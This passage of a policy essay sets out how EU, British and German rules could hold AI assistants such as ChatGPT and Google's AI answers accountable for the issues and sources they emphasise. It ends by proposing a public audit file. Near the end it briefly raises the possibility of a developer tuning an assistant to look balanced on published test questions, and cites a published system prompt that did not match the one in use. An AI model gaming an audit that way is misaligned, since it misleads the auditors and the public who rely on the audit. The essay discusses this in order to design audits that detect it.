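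At least once a year, OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT creates, and it will have to do so again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include harm to elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Act names media pluralism. They think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. If ChatGPT began choosing news for millions of Europeans in a briefing they hadn't requested, that feature would be an obvious candidate for an extra assessment.

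The Act does not mention agenda-setting, however, and OpenAI will decide how to study these risks. It could write at length about foreign propagandists and say little about its own ranking. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, reviews earlier companies' assessments. One of its tests is whether a company treats a risk as a product of its own design or only of misuse by others.

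OpenAI must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global revenue for failing to comply. For elections, a simple measure might be to start from the official list of parties on the ballot. But a political institution that can fine a developer over "civic discourse" could also push the developer toward answers the institution likes. The American government already accuses the EU of infringing free speech through such rules. The risk of such pressure would be lower if the Commission asked OpenAI to measure and publish which issues ChatGPT emphasizes, without telling it which ones to emphasize.

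An independent auditor paid by OpenAI will check each year whether the company has met its duties. OpenAI must eventually publish the audit and the risk assessment, though it may remove confidential information. The first companies under these rules published their reports about 15 months after their duties began. On that timetable, OpenAI's reports would appear in spring 2028, a year after France elects a president.

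Regulators can ask sooner, and under the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, they can require a company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms. After a shift like the August 2026 fall in Reddit's citations, the Commission could ask OpenAI what it had changed instead of inferring the cause from the assistant's answers.

Researchers get two routes to data, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes. Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish media regulator, which will help supervise ChatGPT. Researchers can apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, or ask a national regulator to approve them for access to internal data. The public route will probably yield little, because conversations with ChatGPT are private. The internal route could supply most of what outside studies of agenda-setting lack:

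- the share of questions about public affairs that leave the subject open
- how often memory changes which issues an answer raises
- how often users accept suggested follow-up questions.

The research must concern one of the risks the Act covers, and a company can ask the regulator to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets. AlgorithmWatch is already using the internal route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

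### Fair ranking in Britain

The British rules came from competition law. In October 2025 the CMA decided that Google's power in search was entrenched enough for the CMA to impose special rules on the company. It has since imposed two that apply to AI answers. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated 17 June, requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has signed a commercial agreement with it, and it must apply the same criteria to its own content. Google has until mid-December 2026 to comply.

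The CMA's requirement applies only to Google's search, not to the separate Gemini app. A similar rule for OpenAI would be valuable, because the company would have to show that *Welt*'s prominence in ChatGPT was not due to Axel Springer's licensing deal.

Google must also give publishers 30 business days' notice of material changes if publishers could act to avoid losing rank, and 15 if they could not but the change may cause large shifts that Google can explain. Google proposed the shorter period, arguing that longer notice would delay improvements for users. The CMA gives a February 2026 change as an example of the second kind. It affected which local stories people see in Discover, Google's feed of articles. Discover chooses stories without a search, so such a notice could reveal a change in the agenda itself.

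Google has to give notice only if it can explain the change, so it might owe none if a retrained model started to give more weight to different sources for reasons that nobody at Google understood. It also need not announce everyday improvements or reveal anything that would help people manipulate its results.

Publishers can complain to Google if a material change harms a British market. Google must tell the CMA when at least 50 publishers have done so within 30 business days. The CMA had proposed that Google investigate the harm itself, but Google objected that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed. A publisher can't use this route to complain only that a rival overtook it. A reader can't use it to complain that AI Overviews neglect housing, because it is only for people who publish on the web.

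The CMA also dropped its plan for an initial independent audit of Google's ranking. Several publishers had supported the audit, while Google called it unnecessary and offered to audit itself. Google must now submit an implementation plan and report every six months in the first year, then yearly if the CMA is satisfied. The CMA will rely first on what Google submits, though it can still order an outside expert's report or open an investigation.

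### What publishers can withhold and learn

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (3 June 2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold material from its AI products, down to single pages, and forbids it to lower their ordinary search ranking in response. The control covers both the pages that an answer draws on and the text used to train the models. Robots.txt did not offer this choice, and a British newspaper that wanted to appear in Google's ordinary results could not easily keep its articles out of the AI answers above them. Google has nine months to make all the changes.

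Google argued that page-level controls would be costly and make answers inconsistent, but later accepted that they were feasible. The CMA kept them because a newspaper might withhold its investigations but leave its breaking news available. Publishers will therefore influence which of their subjects AI answers can cover, as well as whether their names appear. Some publishers doubt that using the control is a realistic option because AI Overviews are so prominent. If the most reliable publishers do use it, the remaining sources could be worse, as happened when publishers blocked other companies' crawlers.

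Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give users a way to reach them. Google replied that it already had every incentive to do this and that a strict rule would fill answers with dozens of marginal links. The CMA removed a reference to sources that made a "significant contribution" because nobody can reliably identify such sources. It also dropped a plan to make Google publish measures of factual accuracy, since rivals would not have to publish theirs.

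The audience figures may be the most useful part for studying the agenda. Google must tell each publisher how often its content appeared in AI features and how often people clicked. Suppose 20 newspapers pooled these figures and Google reported them page by page. If housing stories made up 30% of the papers' appearances in ordinary results but 10% in AI answers, housing would be much less prominent in Google's AI answers than in its ordinary search. The papers would have to compare similar searches, because some kinds of question trigger AI answers more often than others. Publishers asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said these would be volatile and misleading because users move between the two features, and the CMA did not require them.

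### Germany's rules for media intermediaries

Germany regulates the same kind of power to protect diversity of opinion rather than competition. Since November 2020 the federal states' media treaty has covered "media intermediaries", such as search engines and social networks, that reach at least a million users a month in Germany. They must publish their main criteria for selecting and presenting content, how they weigh those criteria, and an understandable explanation of their algorithms. Those with especially strong influence over the visibility of journalism must not discriminate between journalistic outlets. Discrimination means systematically departing from the published criteria without good reason, or using criteria that unfairly hinder some outlets.

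Regulators therefore also judge a company against its published criteria. One advantage over the British approach is that a company can be in breach if its ranking departs from its own description. But this also gives companies an incentive to write vague descriptions, which are hard to depart from.

In 2020, Google began showing information from the German health ministry's website in prominent boxes beside searches about illnesses. Media regulators opened proceedings under the new treaty. In February 2021, a Munich court halted the arrangement under competition law after the health site NetDoktor sued. An assistant that favoured a ministry's account of its own policy would raise a similar problem.

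It is doubtful whether the German rules apply to ChatGPT. They cover services that present other people's journalism without combining it into a single product, and an assistant arguably combines it when it writes an answer. The EU's highest court also ruled in 2023 that a member state can't impose general duties of this kind on online services based in another member state. OpenAI and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland.

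### Sworn owners and audited circulation

In 1912 the US Congress made disclosure a condition of cheap postal rates for newspapers and magazines. They had to label articles they were paid to print and publish sworn statements naming their editors and owners. Daily papers also had to include their paid circulation in these statements. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1913.

Publishers still had a reason to exaggerate their circulation, because it determined what they could charge for advertising. In 1914 advertisers, agencies and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations, whose auditors inspected newspapers' records. The audits worked largely because a paper that refused one risked losing advertisers. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to demand an audit of which issues an assistant emphasizes, so a public body or a charity would probably have to pay for one.

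American broadcasters had to disclose something closer to an agenda. From 1971 the FCC expected applicants for a licence to interview local leaders and survey the public about the community's problems, and say which programmes would deal with them. It dropped the surveys in the 1980s, but stations must still file a public quarterly list of important local issues and the programmes that covered them. But the station picks the issues, so the list doesn't show what it ignored.

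### Fair to outlets, unfair to issues

Rules against discrimination protect publishers, but a ranking system can treat all publishers alike and still favour some issues. Suppose an assistant ranks recent pages higher. This rule is objective, often sensible and the same for all outlets. But police reports lead to new crime stories every hour, while new housing figures may come out once a quarter, so the assistant will tend to lead with crime, whichever newspaper it cites. A regulator looking for discrimination would find none, because no outlet has lost anything it was entitled to.

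Published criteria would not expose this either. "Relevance, quality and freshness" could describe almost any search system. A complete account of the system might run to thousands of pages that few people could read, and it still would not predict how often crime came first. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European rule that makes companies explain their recommendations in plain language, including the relative importance of each factor, applies to online platforms. ChatGPT is a search engine under the Act, so the rule doesn't clearly apply to it.

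Readers would learn more from published results, such as "answers to open questions now lead with crime 40% of the time, up from 25%", than from a list of ranking factors. Outsiders could also check the results.

An auditor would still need a standard for judging the 40%. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that audit firms defined key terms differently in the first audits of recommendation systems under the DSA. A standard for issues is harder to set, since the same 40% could look excessive compared with the news but modest compared with the posts of a party that campaigns on crime.

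An auditor can compare an assistant with its own past, which avoids having to decide how much attention a topic such as crime deserves. If crime's share of answers rises from 25% to 40% in a week when its share of the news rises from 20% to 22%, the news probably explains little of the increase, and the auditor can ask the developer about the rest. But this test would miss an assistant that was skewed from the start, or one that drifted by half a percentage point a week. The auditor should therefore also report how the assistant's attention to each topic differs from that of the news, the polls and the parties, without declaring any one of them correct.

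### A workable audit file

An independent body could keep a public file on each major assistant, much as stations keep theirs, but with outsiders choosing the questions.

| Part of the file | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that leave the subject open and 100 that name an issue, in the country's main languages |
| Accounts | New accounts in the ordinary app, plus test accounts with planted histories |
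| Frequency | Every question five times a week, on different days |
| Sources | HHI, the main outlets, and how often answers name or link to them |
| Issues | Each issue's share of the space, and rank comparisons with the news, polls and parties |
| Framing | Balance and coverage of arguments on a few issues each quarter |
| Refusals | Which questions the assistant declines |
| Change log | Dated changes to the model, system prompt, search, ranking and licensing deals |
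| Publication | Weekly figures, a quarterly report, and the full answers after a delay |

Four assistants would produce 4,000 answers a week, or 208,000 a year. Software could code most of them, with people checking samples.

If the file tracks 15 issues in four assistants, it makes 60 comparisons a week, and a 5% significance level will flag about three of them by chance even when nothing has changed. Repeating each flagged comparison on fresh answers before publishing an alert would cut false alarms to about one every seven weeks (60 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.15 a week).

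The auditor should publish half of the questions and keep the rest secret until it replaces them. Google told the CMA that disclosure can help people manipulate its systems, and a developer could also tune its assistant to a published test. If the assistant looked much more balanced on the published questions than on the secret ones, that would be evidence of tuning.

The change log is the only part that needs the developer's help. An auditor could compare it with the weekly figures and look for shifts that have no entry in the log, such as the sudden fall in ChatGPT's citations of major publishers. The developer's software could also send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, whenever the live instructions changed. This would be meant to prevent a repeat of July 2025, when xAI's published prompt was not the full text in use. The fingerprint keeps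 the instructions confidential, but anyone who later sees them can recalculate the code and confirm that they match. An inspector would have to check that the fingerprint came from the running system.

Google's other objections are easier to meet. It complained that a duty on one company would give its rivals an advantage, so the file should cover every large assistant. It also said that detailed figures would be volatile, which the auditor can handle by publishing margins of error. Developers should have perhaps two weeks to respond to each quarterly report, and the auditor should publish their replies with it.

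The EU has the strongest legal basis for such a file. The Commission could ask OpenAI for a log of changes when it checks the company's measures against election risks, and approved researchers could request the usage data needed to weight the questions. Elsewhere, auditors would depend on public access to the apps, but developers' terms of service often forbid automated questioning. Under *Moody*, an American law requiring a change log could not unduly burden developers' speech, and a dated list of factual changes is more likely to pass that test than a duty to justify each answer.
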